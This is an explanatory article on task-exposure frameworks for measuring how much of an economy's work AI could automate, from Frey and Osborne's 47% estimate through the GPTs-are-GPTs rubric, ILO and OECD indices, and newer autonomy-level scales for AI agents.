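# Task-exposure frameworks for measuring how much of an economy's work AI can automate

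## What it means for a task to be exposed to AI

A task-exposure framework is a method for estimating how much of an economy's work artificial intelligence (AI) could do. Economists break each occupation into tasks, judge what AI can do with each task, and add up the judgements, giving more weight to tasks that take more time, earn more pay or yield more output. Published estimates range from less than a twentieth to well over a third of an economy's work.

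Most of these estimates start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and activities of about 900 occupations. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, count 18,796 task statements in release 30.2. Labour market analysts supplied the original descriptions (Frey and Osborne, 2013, *The Future of Employment*), and surveys of workers and occupational experts have kept them up to date since.

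For example, O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks for an occupation that employed about 1.6 million Americans in 2024. Clerks post debits and credits in accounting software, reconcile bank records and match invoices to orders. They also take in cash and cheques, answer the telephone and file papers. Software can plausibly do much of the posting from start to finish, but it cannot take cheques to the bank. A single rating for the whole occupation would ignore one kind of work or the other, which is the main reason researchers rate tasks rather than occupations.

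### Exposure, automation and adoption

*The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as one of the capabilities a worker brings to it. Reconciling a bank account, for example, is a task that requires the skill of numeracy. Calling a task exposed means judging that AI could perform it or greatly speed it up, for instance by halving the time it takes.

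A task judged to be exposed may be automated, meaning AI does it in place of a person, or augmented, meaning AI helps a person who still does it. If software drafts the monthly reconciliation and a clerk checks it, AI has augmented the task. If the firm stops checking the drafts, the task becomes automated, even though the AI's capabilities have not changed.

Adoption means actual use by workers or firms. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) matched about a million conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, from December 2024 and January 2025 to O*NET tasks. They found use in at least a quarter of the tasks in roughly 36% of occupations, but in at least three quarters of the tasks in only about 4%. They classed 57% of the use as augmentation and 43% as automation. These figures cover one company's product at an early date,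 and they may include use by people outside the matched occupation, such as someone trying to lose weight who asks a question a dietitian might ask. Even a perfect measure of adoption would not show which tasks are exposed, because Claude may well have been able to do tasks that nobody used it for.

Exposure does not imply job loss either, since similar scores can accompany growth in one occupation and decline in another. In research summarised in the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025), Erik Vasilauskas and Mike Horrigan compared exposure measures for US occupations with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2023 to 2033. The bureau expects some exposed occupations to grow, including accountants and information security analysts, and others, including data entry and payroll clerks, to keep declining, though its projections could be wrong.

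AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with tools such as a browser, files or code, complicate the use of the task as a unit of measurement. Gupta and Kumar count a system as an agent if it receives a goal instead of a single task, chooses and uses its own tools, tracks its progress from step to step, and delivers a finished product without human intervention. They argue that rating tasks one at a time misses what such a system can do to a job, because coordinating the tasks no longer requires a person. In their example, an agent closes the monthly books at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, and one reviewer corrects the errors of fifty such agents. They say a firm would then abolish the role rather than keep bookkeepers on for "the leftover 20% of tasks". The numbers are hypothetical, and the example treats a shortfall in quality as if it were a set of leftover tasks. The objection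 is still serious, because a list of 28 separate task statements has no entry for coordinating them.

### Where the task approach comes from

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to explain why the spread of computers went along with greater use of college-educated workers. They called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them in code. Computers replace people in routine tasks, they argued, and make people more productive in nonroutine problem-solving and communication. Their model puts this in one line:

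Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × M^β

Here Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, M is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The bracket adds routine labour and computer capital together, so cheaper computers lower the pay for routine work. More of either raises what an extra hour of nonroutine work produces.

US data on job tasks from 1960 to 1998 supported the model. From the 1970s, labour moved away from routine tasks, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name, which a count of workers by occupation would have missed.

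The boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks has shifted over time, so an exposure label should include the date it was assigned. In 2003, Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of nonroutine tasks. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne judged that both problems were understood well enough for programmers to automate many related tasks.

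Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, built a more general model in which firms allocate tasks to labour or capital (machines and software). Making a shirt, for example, requires design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, marketing and transport, and either labour or capital can do each of these. In the model, tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, with a point I between them. Capital does the tasks up to I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, where every task keeps a constant share of value added (output minus bought-in inputs), labour's share equals N − I.

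Suppose the line runs from 0 to 1 and I is at 0.4. Workers then receive 60% of value added. Automation that moves I to 0.5 cuts their share to 50%, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. New tasks that people do better than machines can move N to 1.1 and bring the share back to 60%, which is the reinstatement effect. Automation also has a productivity effect, in which cheaper production raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do, so total pay can rise even while labour's share of value added falls.

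In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, an exposure study estimates how far the automation threshold, I, could move. It does not estimate changes in N, which rises as new tasks are created and has mattered a great deal. By their account, about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

### The dispute over 47% and 9%

The best-known early estimate, by Frey and Osborne, rated whole occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of the 70 occupations the group felt most confident about. They labelled an occupation 1 if they considered all of its tasks automatable, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. To extend the estimate to 702 occupations, they picked nine variables that O*NET scores for every occupation and that represent things machines did badly. These variables concern perception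 and manipulation (e.g. finger dexterity), creativity (e.g. originality) and social intelligence (e.g. negotiation). They then trained a classifier, a statistical program that learns from labelled examples, to estimate from the nine scores the probability that an occupation should be labelled 1.

Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk, and those below 0.3 as low risk. In 2010, 47% of US employment was in high-risk occupations, 19% in medium-risk ones and 33% in low-risk ones. Frey and Osborne thought the high-risk occupations could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

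Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that the probability of automation was 98% for bookkeeping clerks and 92% for retail salespeople. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) reports that only 24% of bookkeeping clerks and 4% of retail salespeople could do their work without group work or face-to-face contact.

Arntz and colleagues attached Frey and Osborne's scores to individual American workers in PIAAC, an OECD survey of adults' skills that also asks what people do at work. They then fitted a regression that predicted the score from each worker's own tasks, along with education, income, sex and other characteristics. The share of workers whose predicted score reached 70% was 9% in the United States and averaged 9% across 21 OECD countries, with Korea at 6% and Austria at 12%.

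Much of the gap comes from the 70% cut-off. Frey and Osborne's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so many jobs exceed the cut-off, while the predictions of Arntz and colleagues cluster towards the middle, so few do. A job whose score falls from 98% to 65% drops out of the count, though it is still not safe. Osborne and Frey (2018) report in *Automation and the future of work* that a later OECD study put 14% of jobs across OECD countries at high risk and another 32% at a risk of between 50 and 70%. Lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% would thus have raised the headline figure from 14% to 46%.

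It is harder to say whether the bunching reflects real differences between workers. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, found that allowing for the range of tasks within occupations lowers the US figure from 38% to 9%, other things equal. By that estimate, task variation explains most of the gap between the two studies, and their other differences explain the remaining nine points. Osborne and Frey find this hard to believe, since truck drivers do much the same work everywhere. They also object to the regression's inputs, such as education, because a doctorate would not protect a taxi driver from a self-driving car. The objection to the inputs is fair, but the argument about truck drivers is weaker, because bookkeepers evidently do differ from one another in how much of their work involves other people, as do salespeople.

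Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, attribute most of the gap to the choice of statistical model. They asked 35 Austrian experts whether technology would replace a significant part of the characteristic tasks of the country's 100 most common occupations within ten years. They then combined the answers with survey data on individual workers in two kinds of model. A model with a yes-or-no outcome, like Frey and Osborne's, classified far more jobs as at risk than one that used the experts' average answer. Both models allowed for differences between workers, so those differences cannot explain the result.

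The yes-or-no model, however, was trained only on occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed, much as Frey and Osborne had labelled only the cases they felt sure of. Leaving out the doubtful occupations tends to push predictions towards the extremes, so the 9% is not simply a corrected version of the 47%. Neither figure was a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne describe theirs as an estimate of exposure with no timetable. Arntz and colleagues warn that firms adopt technology slowly, that workers can switch tasks, and that new technology also creates jobs.

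### The steps of an estimate

Gupta and Kumar regard the dispute as unresolved but see a working consensus that labels for whole occupations are too coarse. An estimate that starts from tasks goes through these steps:

1. List the tasks in each occupation. For bookkeeping clerks, these are the 28 statements in O*NET.
2. Label each task by what AI could do with it, either with a yes or no or with a score.
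3. Choose the threshold at which a task counts as exposed. Halving the time a task takes is a much easier test to pass than needing no person at any step.
4. Weight the tasks within each occupation, and the occupations within the economy. Suppose the tasks that pass the threshold take up 65% of a bookkeeping clerk's time (an invented figure). With 1.6 million clerks and a median wage of $50,670, the occupation's wage bill is roughly $82 billion, of which about $53 billion pays for exposed tasks.
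5. Sum these amounts over all occupations and divide by the economy's total wages. Other studies use employment or output in place of wages.
6. In some studies, strike out the tasks for which AI would cost more than the worker does.

Gupta and Kumar do not follow this order, and where the threshold is applied matters. They multiply each task's importance by a score for AI capability, by the degree to which an agent could complete the task without handing it back to a person, and by a forecast of regional adoption. They apply their cut-offs of 0.35 for moderate risk and 0.65 for high risk only after summing these products. They project that 93.2% of the 236 occupations they analysed will have crossed the moderate-risk cut-off in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. Yet credit analysts and judges, whom they highlight as exposed, score no more than 0.47, well below the high-risk cut-off. Because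 forecast adoption is one of the factors, the scores would rise as firms adopted AI even if its capabilities did not improve.

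## How a task is labelled as exposed

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known rules for deciding whether a task is exposed to large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The first "GPT" in the title refers to OpenAI's family of models, and the second stands for general-purpose technology, an invention such as printing or the steam engine that spreads through a whole economy.

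"GPTs are GPTs" defines a task as exposed if access to an LLM, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped.

### The rubric of 2023

Raters applied a written set of rules, or rubric, to each task. They had to imagine a worker of average expertise who has a laptop, the usual software and any computer tools that the task statement mentions, but no other physical equipment. This worker also has OpenAI's most powerful model, which the rubric describes as able to take in about 2,000 words and ignorant of the past year's events unless the user supplies them. The rater then chooses one of four labels:

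- E0 (no exposure): the LLM cannot halve the time at equal quality. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as demonstrations in person, also belong here.
- E1 (direct exposure): the LLM alone, through a chat window, can halve the time. Typical cases are writing or editing text and code, translating, and summarising documents of medium length.
- E2 (exposure through added software): the LLM alone may not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would. Such software might search a company's own records, fetch current facts from the internet or suggest live replies to customer service agents.
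- E3 (exposure through images): the LLM together with a system that can view, caption and create images brings a significant saving, for example by reading text from PDFs. Eloundou and colleagues kept this label separate to make the rating easier, then merged it into E2 in all their results.

They admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because it was easy for raters to apply, and they set it high because they expected actual savings to be smaller than the ratings implied.

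E2 is the weakest part of the rubric because it depends on what a rater finds easy to imagine and sets no limit on what the software may cost. In one worked example, the rubric labels negotiating purchases or contracts E2 on the grounds that each party could write down its view and let an LLM resolve the dispute, although negotiation seems to need a lot of human interaction, which points to E0. Eloundou and colleagues report that both the human raters and GPT-4, the OpenAI model they used as a second rater, tended to have trouble labelling tasks like this one, where many people would have to change their habits before the technology could help.

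The human raters directly labelled only a subset of the 19,265 tasks. They also labelled O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", broader descriptions that several occupations can share, and the researchers then applied those labels to the tasks under each activity. The activity "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a window and an online merchant who confirms orders by e-mail, and a single label cannot suit both. GPT-4 avoided this problem because it rated each task together with its occupation.

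### From labels to scores

Three examples from the rubric show how the labels work. Quality inspectors' task of adjusting, cleaning or repairing defective products is E0, because more than half of it must be done by hand. Computer scientists' task of applying theoretical expertise to create new technology is E1, on the reasoning that the model learned the theory in training and can take in the rest as text. That was a generous view of a 2023 model. Allergists' task of prescribing medication such as antihistamines is E2, because a model can suggest diagnoses and draft prescriptions and case notes, but a doctor still has to make the final decision.

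Eloundou and colleagues turn the labels into three scores for each occupation, where E1 and E2 now stand for the share of its tasks with that label:

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

Suppose an occupation consisted of the three tasks above, equally weighted. Its α would be 33%, its β 50% and its ζ 67%. If a new version of the chatbot made the extra software for the prescribing task unnecessary, that task would move from E2 to E1. Then α would double to 67%, β would rise to 67% and ζ would stay at 67%.

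An occupation's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. O*NET marks tasks as core or supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues usually give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the repair work were core and the other two tasks supplemental, the original scores would fall to 25%, 37.5% and 50%. But all core tasks count equally, regardless of their importance to the job. The researchers concede that this produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, though weighting tasks by importance did not change their overall findings much.

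They treat the α score as a lower bound because it is calculated as if nobody will build anything around the model. The ζ score is an upper bound because it counts all the software that raters imagined as if it already existed and worked. The β score, their default, gives such software half credit to allow for the investment it would take. The half is a convention and does not come from any measurement of costs or of how much software firms will build. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which reports a new set of ratings by AI models, calls the credit for unbuilt software "a choice that no data can settle". That is true of any forecast made today, although tasks will move from E2 to E1 as developers build the software.

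### What the 80% and 19% mean

The headline results of *GPTs are GPTs* use the β score. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The other two scores give very different results for the same workforce.

| Score | Average share of an occupation's tasks that is exposed | US workers with half or more of their tasks exposed |
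|---|---|---|
| α (E1) | 14% | about 3% |
| β (E1 + 0.5 × E2) | 30–34% | about 19% |
| ζ (E1 + E2) | 46–55% | up to 49% |

Where the table gives a range, the lower figure comes from the human raters and the higher one from GPT-4. The 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* reports similar extremes. It estimates that 1.8% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by LLMs with simple interfaces, and that this share rises to just over 46% once likely software is included. Anyone quoting a figure from this work should therefore say which score it uses, because the choice can change the figure more than tenfold.

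The 19% is also easy to misread because β counts an E2 task as half a task. An occupation scores 50% if an LLM can speed up every task, but only with extra software. An occupation also scores 50% if an LLM alone can speed up half its tasks and nothing can speed up the rest. Both count as having "half their tasks exposed", although the whole job might change in the first and only part of it in the second.

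All these ratings date from 2023. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models when the raters did their work, though the researchers had also seen what GPT-4 could do. The rubric treats web search, long documents and images as additions to the LLM, but AI products now routinely handle all three, so many tasks rated E2 in 2023 would be E1 today. Occupations that rely on programming and writing scored high, while those that rely on science and critical thinking scored low. If the tasks were rated again, the low scores for science may well be among the first results to change.

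The scores are still widely used. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call them a central input to the debate on the future of work, and argue that their limitations have grown as researchers apply them to times and places further from those of the original ratings.

### Halving the time is not automating the task

A task that passes the test still involves a person, because the rater imagines a worker using the LLM. Suppose a bookkeeping clerk spends four hours on the monthly reconciliation and new software cuts this to two. The whole task then counts as exposed, though the clerk still spends two hours on it. If all of an occupation's tasks took equally long and every rating were correct, an α of 14% would guarantee a saving of only 7% of working time. The saving would be larger if the software cut the time for exposed tasks by more than half.

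In practice, the label may be closer to automation than its definition suggests. When Eloundou and colleagues tried out the threshold, they found that it corresponded closely to whether an LLM, or software built on one, could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. But in the allergist's case, the remaining part is the decision, which is arguably what the patient pays for. The researchers do not claim to distinguish helping workers from replacing them, and they offer exposure only as a proxy for potential economic impact. Judging whether AI could complete a task without a person requires a different kind of scale, such as the autonomy levels that researchers use for AI agents.

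Conversely, a task may have little exposure because older software already automates it. Another worked example in the rubric is booking a table at a restaurant. According to the explanation, reservation services such as Resy already do this, and it is unclear what an LLM would add. The task is still labelled E2 because someone could build a tool that lets a user ask the LLM to make the booking. A stricter rater might well have chosen E0. The rubric measures what LLMs add to existing tools, which is narrower than how much of a task machines can do.

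### Rating abilities instead of tasks

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018), in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, started from the abilities a job requires, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning or a steady arm and hand. The International Labour Organization's research brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) describes the method. Experts assessed progress in uses of AI such as image recognition and language modelling. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged how closely each use related to each ability. Felten and colleagues then averaged the results over the abilities an occupation needs, giving more weight to those that O*NET rates as more important.

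As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose AI scores 0.8 for oral comprehension and 0.2 for arm–hand steadiness. An occupation that needs only these two abilities, with importance ratings of 4 and 1, scores (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.68. With the importance ratings swapped, the score falls to 0.32.

In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), the same researchers measured exposure to language modelling alone. Telemarketers ranked among the most exposed occupations, along with university and college teachers of English, foreign languages and history.

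The method does not depend on an exhaustive list of tasks, and it covers physical as well as mental abilities. But its scores are relative, so they can rank occupations but cannot, without further assumptions, give the share of the economy's work that is exposed. A score of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of a job's work is exposed, because nobody has set a threshold for how much AI must be able to do before an ability counts as covered.

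### Matching patents to task descriptions

The economist Michael Webb used patents instead of ratings to measure exposure. He picked out AI patents by keywords such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task statements. A patent for detecting fraud would match a task that involves detecting fraud. The more an occupation's tasks overlap with the patents, the higher its exposure. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* reports that Webb compiled 8,000 verb-noun pairs from 16,400 patents.

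Patents record actual inventions, so the method avoids the optimism of experts guessing what AI will do. But according to the ILO brief, many patented technologies never reach commercial scale, and patents do not protect many of the most important AI systems. Word matching can also miss a task when its description and the patent use different terms for the same activity. Webb's scores predate ChatGPT, so they reflect an earlier generation of AI that had little of the general writing and reasoning ability the 2023 rubric was designed to capture.

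Webb applied the same technique separately to software patents and robot patents, so it is one of the few approaches that can compare different technologies by the same measure.

### The ILO's refined index

Two occupations can have the same average score even if AI can do very different shares of their individual tasks. In one, AI might be moderately good at every task, so each scores 0.5. In another, it might do half the tasks almost perfectly and be nearly useless for the rest, so half score 0.9 and half score 0.1. Both average 0.5, but the second worker would have a clearer set of tasks left to do.

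The ILO's 2025 index, built with Poland's National Research Institute, classifies occupations by the mean and standard deviation of their task scores. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) describe the method in *Disruption without Dividend?*. The index's creators started from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's occupational classification instead of O*NET, and combined a survey of 1,640 workers with expert review and ratings by generative AI. The scores reflect how feasible it seems to automate each task with generative AI tools. The six categories are not exposed, minimal exposure, and four rising "gradients" of exposure. Occupations in Gradient 1 have a low mean and a wide spread, which suggests that AI would help with some tasks and leave others to people. Those in Gradient 4 have the highest mean and a narrow spread, which suggests a greater risk of automation.

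The change of source material seems to have made little difference to how occupations rank. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.954 between the ILO's occupation scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues. The two sets of scores could still disagree about how much work is exposed, because they can correlate this closely even if one is consistently higher.

A label that is accurate in one country can also be inaccurate in another. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that about 32% of employment is exposed in high-income countries and about 15% in low-income ones. They use surveys of what people do at work to show that workers in developing countries perform far fewer nonroutine analytical tasks than those in rich countries, even within the same highly exposed occupations. The standard scores assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, so they overstate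 exposure in poorer countries.

### The OECD's capability gap

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in 2026, compares what an occupation requires with what AI can currently do. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists nine domains. Five are cognitive: language; creativity; problem-solving; memory, learning and knowledge; and critical thinking and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). A sixth is social interaction. The other three concern the physical world: vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. Each domain has a five-level scale, with the top level representing full human equivalence. When the OECD introduced the scales in 2025, it placed the AI systems of the time between levels 2 and 3.

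The output is the gap between the level a job requires and the level AI has reached, so a lower number means higher exposure. If a job requires level 4 in problem-solving and AI is at level 2, the gap in that domain is two levels. Office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales.

Because the requirements and the capabilities are separate inputs, the OECD can update the measure when AI improves, or test the effect of a possible improvement, without rating every occupation again. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks*, a rise of one level in AI's cognitive capabilities would extend exposure to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. AI has improved quickly since 2025, so a result based on the original levels could soon be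 outdated. The scales are also coarse, and a model could get much better at a particular task without moving up a level.

### Physical work, judgement and responsibility

Eloundou and colleagues list 34 occupations with no exposed tasks on any of their measures, among them dishwashers, short-order cooks, stonemasons and roofers' helpers. Their rubric assumes a worker with a laptop but no robot, so these zeros are not evidence that machines cannot do the work. On the OECD measure, which includes vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence, food preparation and production work are close to what AI can do. This may be partly because these jobs require only modest language and reasoning skills, so the gap between what they require and what AI can do is smaller.

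Measures built specifically for robots support the same conclusion. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) presents a score that correlates at 0.79 with Webb's robot measure across 332 occupations, but correlates negatively with measures of exposure to LLMs. Jobs with little exposure to LLMs thus tend to have more exposure to robots, and an estimate that uses only LLM ratings omits most of that exposure.

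For work that depends on judgement, the methods can give nearly opposite results. Felten and colleagues found in 2023 that legal services were among the industries most exposed to language modelling, and that college teachers of several subjects were near the top of their list of occupations. On the OECD measure, legal and teaching occupations are among the furthest from current AI, with a gap of 5.8, and only community and social service occupations have a larger gap, at 6.4. The two results are compatible because lawyers and teachers work with language all day, so the abilities they use overlap heavily with what LLMs do. That overlap shows that AI is relevant to their jobs, but it is little evidence of whether AI is good enough to do them. Both jobs also need social understanding and critical thinking at a level that, by the OECD's assessment, AI has not reached.

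None of these methods measures responsibility directly. The OECD finds that jobs with a lot of responsibility are far from AI's current capabilities, but responsibility is not one of its nine domains, so it can affect the result only to the extent that such jobs also demand more of the skills the OECD does measure. Patents describe what a machine does but not who is responsible for the outcome. Under the 2023 rubric, prescribing medication counts as exposed even though a doctor must make the final decision. Better AI will not remove any legal requirement for that doctor's signature.

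The choice of method also affects which workers appear most exposed. The ILO brief reports a correlation of −0.56 between wages and Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores, so lower-paid work looked more at risk. The correlation is positive for the newer measures, at 0.27 for Webb, 0.42 for Eloundou and colleagues, and 0.54 for Felten and colleagues. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, respond to such differences by averaging the scores of five models, including one of their own. This is sensible for someone choosing between careers, who only needs a ranking that doesn't depend too much on one set of assumptions. It is less useful for estimating how much of an economy's work AI could do, because an average of task shares, ability scores and patent matches no longer measures a quantity of work.

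## Autonomy levels for work done by AI agents

The 2023 rubric measures how much time a large language model saves a person who stays in charge of a task, but not whether that person could hand the task over. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) shows that a model can save a lot of time on a task that a person cannot hand over, or little time on one that a person can. A model can help a radiologist write a report much faster, but a licensed radiologist still has to read the images and sign the report. A chatbot saved little time on reconciling a bank statement with the accounts because it could only give advice, but an agent with access to both systems can do the whole reconciliation.

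Checking time also matters. If an agent does a four-hour reconciliation alone but a clerk needs three hours to check it, the task fails the 2023 test, even though the agent has done most of the work. An autonomy threshold instead sets how much of a task an agent must do without a person for the task to count. If it takes checking into account, this measure is more useful than the 2023 test to a firm deciding how many clerks to employ.

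A familiar comparison is driving automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, the car may steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, nobody needs to take over as long as those conditions hold, and at level 5 the car can drive wherever a person could. The biggest change for the driver comes between levels 2 and 3, when they no longer have to watch the road constantly. Scales for office work have a similar step, at which nobody has to follow the work as it proceeds.

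The comparison with self-driving cars fails because O\*NET task statements don't specify the conditions in which the work is done. A level 4 car is designed to work in defined conditions, such as one city in good weather. But "Reconcile bank records" could mean forty transactions a month for a corner shop or forty thousand in three currencies for a wholesaler, and both get the same level.

### Four levels of delegation

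Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published their index in October 2026. It covers every task statement in O\*NET and has four levels:

- L0 (no meaningful role): an agent cannot do or noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task.
- L1 (augmentation): a person does the task and produces the result, with AI helping step by step.
- L2 (partial delegation): given a goal, an agent can carry out substantial parts of the task from start to finish. A person still has to do at least one essential step, or review and correct the work before anyone uses it.
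- L3 (full delegation): given the goal and the necessary access, an agent can complete the whole task to the standard of a competent worker. The person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

The ratings are based on the AI agents that were publicly available in October 2026. The rubric describes these as language models that can run code, browse the web, operate a computer and handle files, and that can work alone on jobs that would take a person several hours. They have no robot bodies. Fixing the date lets a later edition show how much has changed. Raters judge what is technically feasible, regardless of what employers currently do or what the law allows.

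A bank reconciliation is L3 if a manager can accept it as is, and L2 if a clerk has to correct it first. The difference between accepting work and reviewing it can be small in practice, but it determines whether the task counts as fully delegated.

Raters also mark which of four barriers apply to a task:

- Physical: somebody has to be present or handle something.
- Accountability: law, a licence or professional liability requires a person to do the work or sign it.
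- Trust: the task depends on trust, care or persuasion in person.
- Access: the task depends on systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach.

The physical barrier affects 72% to 94% of the work in the manual and service groups. In office jobs the most common barrier is access, which affects 64% of professionals' work and 74% of managers'. Accountability affects 45% of professionals' work but only 11% of clerical work, which helps explain why clerical jobs have by far the largest share of tasks at L3.

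It is less clear how the barriers should affect the levels. Under the rubric, raters should ignore legal limits when they choose a level and record them as an accountability barrier. By that rule, a radiology report that an agent could write to a competent standard would be L3, regardless of who has to sign it. Yet Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give it as an example of a task that stays at L1 or L2. The definition of L3 also assumes access, so a lack of access should not lower the level. If either barrier influenced the raters, some tasks are at L2 for reasons unrelated to what agents can do.

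### Half the tasks, but few in full

Of the task statements, 25.9% were at L0, 24.1% at L1, 47.6% at L2 and 2.4% at L3. Agents can thus do substantial parts of about half the tasks on the list but finish very few alone.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño weight each task by its importance and frequency within the occupation, and each occupation by employment in 146 countries. With these weights, 35.2% of the world's work is at L2 or above and 2.5% is at L3. The share at L2 or above is lower than the unweighted one because so many people work in farming, crafts and manual labour. The weighted share is 51.9% for the United States and 27.8% for India.

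They describe these results as shares of "task time", but their weights do not include how long a task takes. A five-minute check that a clerk makes every day can therefore count for more than a two-day job at the end of each month. The 35.2% also counts every L2 task in full, even though a person still has to do part of it. The raters separately estimated what share of each task's working time an agent could take over, and those estimates averaged 29.5%.

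Full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Many shorter tasks are brief parts of a physical or personal activity, while longer ones tend to include at least one step that needs a person. The 12-minute figure is the raters' estimate, since nobody timed the tasks.

The new scale hardly changes which occupations score highest. Its occupation scores correlate at 0.93 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño said in advance that a correlation above 0.80 would mean their index added little to existing measures of exposure, and they accept that it does not offer a new ranking.

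Autonomy levels add a distinction between degrees of delegation. Bookkeepers belong to an international category called accounting associate professionals, in which all of the work is at L2 or above but only 35.5% is at L3. Even the 100% figure for L2 or above looks too high if the category's 28 tasks are the 28 that O\*NET lists for bookkeeping clerks, because those include receiving cash and cheques.

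### Checks against human ratings

The raters were two AI models made by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. They disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and in those cases the researchers used the lower level. Sonnet's ratings alone would put 35.3% of the world's work at L2 or above, and Haiku's alone would put 51.4% there. The wording of the request also affected the ratings. When the researchers used a standard set of instructions that describes the model as a coding agent with tools, the share of a 1,500-task sample that Sonnet rated L2 or above rose from 38% to 57%.

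The original plan was for three people to rate those 1,500 tasks independently. To save time and money, a group led by one of the two authors, with help from students, instead rated 300 of them without seeing the models' answers. The human ratings exactly matched the models' combined rating for 71% of the tasks. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement with partial credit for near misses, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The group did not record who rated which task, so we can't tell how much its members agreed with one another.

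Despite the high kappa, the human raters and the models disagreed widely about L3. The human raters put 50 of the 300 tasks there, and the models put 42 of those 50 at L2. The finding that full delegation is rare therefore depends heavily on the models' ratings, which classify most of these tasks as needing a person to check the work. Those ratings may be right, but nobody tested them by giving the tasks to an agent. The result for L2 and above is somewhat firmer. The human raters put 46% of the sample there, and the models put 37%.

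### How much human involvement a task needs

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, describe the driving levels as "AI-first" because they start from what the machine does. Their own Human Agency Scale starts from the person:

- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the agent and the person work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
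- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

This scale runs in the opposite direction to the delegation index, so H1 roughly corresponds to L3. The match is loose because L3 requires an acceptable result, while H2 and H3 concern the best one. Suppose an agent reconciles bank records well enough alone, but does it better with a clerk who knows which suppliers always invoice late. The task is then L3 on the delegation index and H3, a partnership, on the other scale. A firm that only wants its books to balance could still do without the clerk.

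Shao and colleagues selected O\*NET tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, they had 1,500 workers rate tasks from their own occupations and 52 AI researchers and practitioners judge what agents could do at the time. The results cover 844 tasks in 104 occupations. At least two experts rated each task, and they agreed only moderately.

Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of the tasks. For 47.5%, workers chose more human involvement than the experts considered necessary, and for the remaining quarter they chose less. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts considered H1 the dominant level in 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents, and H5 the dominant level only for mathematicians and aerospace engineers. These judgements were made in early 2025, and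 the one about mathematicians in particular is now out of date.

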